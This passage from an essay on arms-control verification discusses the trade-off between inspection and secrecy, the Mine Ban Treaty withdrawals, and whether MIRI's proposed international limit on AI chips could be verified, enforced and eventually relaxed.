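λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value that the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war. G is what a cheating state gains by getting the weapons rather than being punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ discounts future benefits. The left side is the most a cheating state could expect to lose through exposure, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Faster production raises λ, so the other state needs a higher τ.

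Inspections raise τ, but they also help the inspecting state in a conflict. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no inspection system will satisfy both sides.

In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, states could always make a deal, however quickly one of them could arm. A state that saw a breach immediately would be no worse off than if it had never made the deal, and it would have saved money in the meantime. This assumes the deal doesn't slow its response, but a state that had closed its own drone factories to comply would respond more slowly. Closing factories therefore protects against a sudden breach but also makes it harder to respond to one.

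Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods:

- Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.
- Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. Spies could see the ships in the yards, and each took years to build. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have shown France how weak its forces were.
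- In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised that they couldn't accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave inspectors much less access. At one factory, a sensor could tell whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off didn't necessarily cause all of it, and three periods are too few to tell how often it is decisive. The Iraqi case is the most convincing because recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials worrying about what inspectors would learn.

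The trade-off is also a problem for the MIRI draft, because its chip register would double as a list of targets. Revealing where its chips are becomes more dangerous for a government as the threat to disable a cheater's chips becomes more credible.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could help if both sides trusted it not to pass on secrets. Better sensors could also help by letting states watch one another from outside. Vaynman's recent book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

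### Telling military and civilian uses apart

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates technologies on two scales to explain why this trade-off is worse for some than for others. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which depends partly on how quickly someone could convert one into the other. "Integration" is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

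They apply the scales to 24 technologies, some of which they rate differently in different periods:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects for a treaty | Warships, tanks and aircraft: treaties with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no treaties |

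They call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they regard as flawed because states can't verify it properly.

Weapons that attack satellites show how a technology can enter this zone. In the 1960s it was easy to tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. A 1984 US government report argued that inspections would reveal too much about other military systems.

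Civilian and military uses of nuclear plants are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But these plants are usually separate from the rest of a country's armed forces and industry, so inspectors learn little about anything else. This helps explain why governments accept inspections.

The two papers, both co-written by Vaynman, disagree about why American and Soviet negotiators failed to freeze long-range missiles in 1964 but agreed on limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the rockets, which became easier to tell apart when military missiles moved into silos and space rockets stayed on open launch pads. If the satellites made the difference, better sensors might eventually make drones and chips easier to limit. If the changes in the rockets mattered more, governments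 should try to make permitted devices look different from forbidden ones. Russell's gap between a drone's computer and its trigger would do this.

### Where drones and AI chips belong

Vaynman and Volpe put all modern drones in the dead zone. They leave out microprocessors because a chip is only a component of a weapon. They say most of the technologies they leave out would also be hard to distinguish and widely used. But they don't count the lack of treaties on those technologies as evidence for their theory, because states had little to gain from limiting them. The ratings below therefore extend their scales to cases they didn't rate separately.

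| Device and rule | Telling uses apart | Spread of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopters, any limit | Hard | Very wide |
| Long-range attack drones, limit on airframes | Fairly easy | Narrow |
| AI chips, limit on what they compute | Hard | Very wide |
| AI chips, limit on large unmonitored clusters | Fairly easy | Very wide |

Quadcopters clearly belong in the dead zone, since soldiers can turn a camera drone into a weapon in minutes and armies use drones for many purposes. A Shahed-type drone, by contrast, has a built-in warhead, comes from a few large factories and has no obvious civilian buyer. A limit on all drones of this type would be closer to a missile treaty, but limiting only the autonomous ones would still be hard to check, because inspectors would have to tell two military uses apart.

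Whether a limit on AI chips can be verified depends more on what it restricts than on the hardware. Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to face insurmountable problems, because the signs of military use are inside the software and governments won't reveal it. This is a strong objection to a treaty that bans only military uses, but the MIRI draft would restrict civilian and military training alike, so inspectors wouldn't need to know a model's purpose. They would need to find large clusters, which are conspicuous above about 10 MW, and check whether those clusters were training new models.

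Chips still rate as highly integrated, because the same data centre may serve hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies. Concentrated ownership reduces the number of sites to inspect, but each site still holds as many secrets. The most promising precedent is therefore the missile sensor of 1987. A rough equivalent for chips would be a power meter that distinguishes training from other work. Chips in clusters too small to see from outside fall back into the dead zone.

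States could avoid some of these problems by restricting civilian products too. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made secret mechanised armies easy to spot. The cost to the economy would have been enormous. A worldwide ban on civilian drones would cost much less, but farmers and film crews would still object, and armies would still want their own drones.

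Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of possession for technologies in the dead zone. States can then respond only after someone has done harm. That may be tolerable for an unlawful drone strike, but it would not work against the danger that worries MIRI, which expects that nobody would survive to respond.

### The mine ban as a test

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is the best available test of whether states will give up a cheap weapon. It bans anti-personnel mines instead of limiting their number, but a government must still decide whether it can do without a weapon that a neighbour keeps.

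For more than 20 years the mine ban treaty worked well among its members. Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual report that tracks the treaty, says 94 states have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine still had stocks long after their deadlines of 2008 and 2010. The United States, China, India and Israel never joined, according to the American Society of International Law. Russia, which has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, never joined either.

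In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their own forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*). Finland soon followed. All five countries gave six months' notice that summer (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026), and the Baltic states were out by the end of December. Poland's withdrawal, the last, took effect on 20 February 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

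Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way, because a state can't withdraw from the treaty while at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension, but Ukraine hasn't returned to compliance.

When a weapon is cheap, the lack of a stockpile does little to guarantee that a country won't build one, as Finland shows. Finland had kept more than 12,000 mines for training and research. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026), published by the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, reports that it now plans to acquire a million. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland all plan to start making mines again.

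Still, most members of the landmine ban have stayed. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, reports 162 current members in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), including three that joined recently. The five states that left all border Russia. This suggests a limit on a cheap weapon can last for decades without the major powers, but mainly among states that don't expect one of those powers to attack them. The states on Russia's border would be even less willing to limit drones, which have been central to Ukraine's defence.

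A ceiling might survive such pressure better than a ban, because a frightened government could ask for a higher number instead of leaving the agreement. Coe and Vaynman add that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since a few hidden weapons change the balance much less. But a ceiling high enough to satisfy Poland might do little to prevent the drone attacks that people fear.

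### Whether a coalition could enforce a limit on chips

MIRI argues that a limit on chips could work even if some countries refused to join. The United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and other suppliers would form a coalition that controlled advanced chips and the machines that make them. Countries outside the coalition couldn't buy replacements as their chips wore out, and cloud companies inside it wouldn't let them train models remotely. Members would also forbid their citizens from helping with banned research anywhere.

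The draft combines this with rewards and penalties. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical and financial help. Countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions. If any country, member or not, seemed to be moving towards superintelligence, the coalition could impose sanctions, then attack its computer systems, then seize, disable or destroy its hardware.

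MIRI itself lists many ways outsiders could weaken the agreement. Researchers might move to countries without restrictions, and companies there could undercut firms that obeyed the rules. Better algorithms developed outside the coalition could eventually cancel out its advantage in chips, although MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years to do this.

A coalition like this is much more plausible for chips than for drones, because no small group of countries controls every part of a quadcopter. But the argument depends on the United States and China having already agreed, which is the hardest part. If China stayed out, it could keep making chips in its own factories. The coalition would then have to threaten a nuclear power, and neither side could be sure that a strike on data centres would not start a war.

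MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as ways to deal with countries that defy a limit, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Although the non-proliferation treaty survived that failure, MIRI's agreement would fail if anyone built even one uncontrolled superintelligence. The coalition is therefore easier to defend as a way to gain time than as a guarantee that no one will build one.

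### When to relax a limit

Governments are more likely to accept a limit if they know how it could end. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting MIRI's restrictions. Researchers would need years of success in alignment (giving AI systems the intended goals) and a consensus on which methods work. Strong controls on misuse would also be necessary, and perhaps a single internationally monitored project to develop AI. These conditions fit the aim of the restrictions, but governments could argue for decades about whether they had been met.

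Finke looked for a model in earlier agreements, including START and the Washington Naval Treaty, and found none that specified what would count as success. They mostly said how long they would last or how a member could leave. He grades possible conditions on how accurately they track the danger, how easily states could verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether they have a good precedent:

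| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and preparedness improve | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The grades are his own judgements. They show a tension between accuracy and verifiability, since anyone can check a date but a date is no evidence of whether AI has become safer. Incidents are easy to count, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one. A period without incidents under the limit is also poor evidence of what would happen without it.

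Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering uncontrolled AI, misuse and damage to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This is more realistic than asking governments to accept a halt with no end date, but if an extension needs everyone's consent, any government that wants to resume could end the agreement by refusing. Developers who expected the limit to expire could also prepare large training runs in advance, so that the breakout came on a known date.

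Under Finke's proposal, a member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if something extraordinary happened, such as an outsider obtaining enough chips to match the leading members and starting to build a data centre. With notice that short, members could resume their own work before the outsider finished. The MIRI draft instead gives a departing state 12 months, during which it must help to neutralise its large chip clusters. That would protect the remaining members much better, but a government leaving because it feared a rival would have little reason to comply. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.
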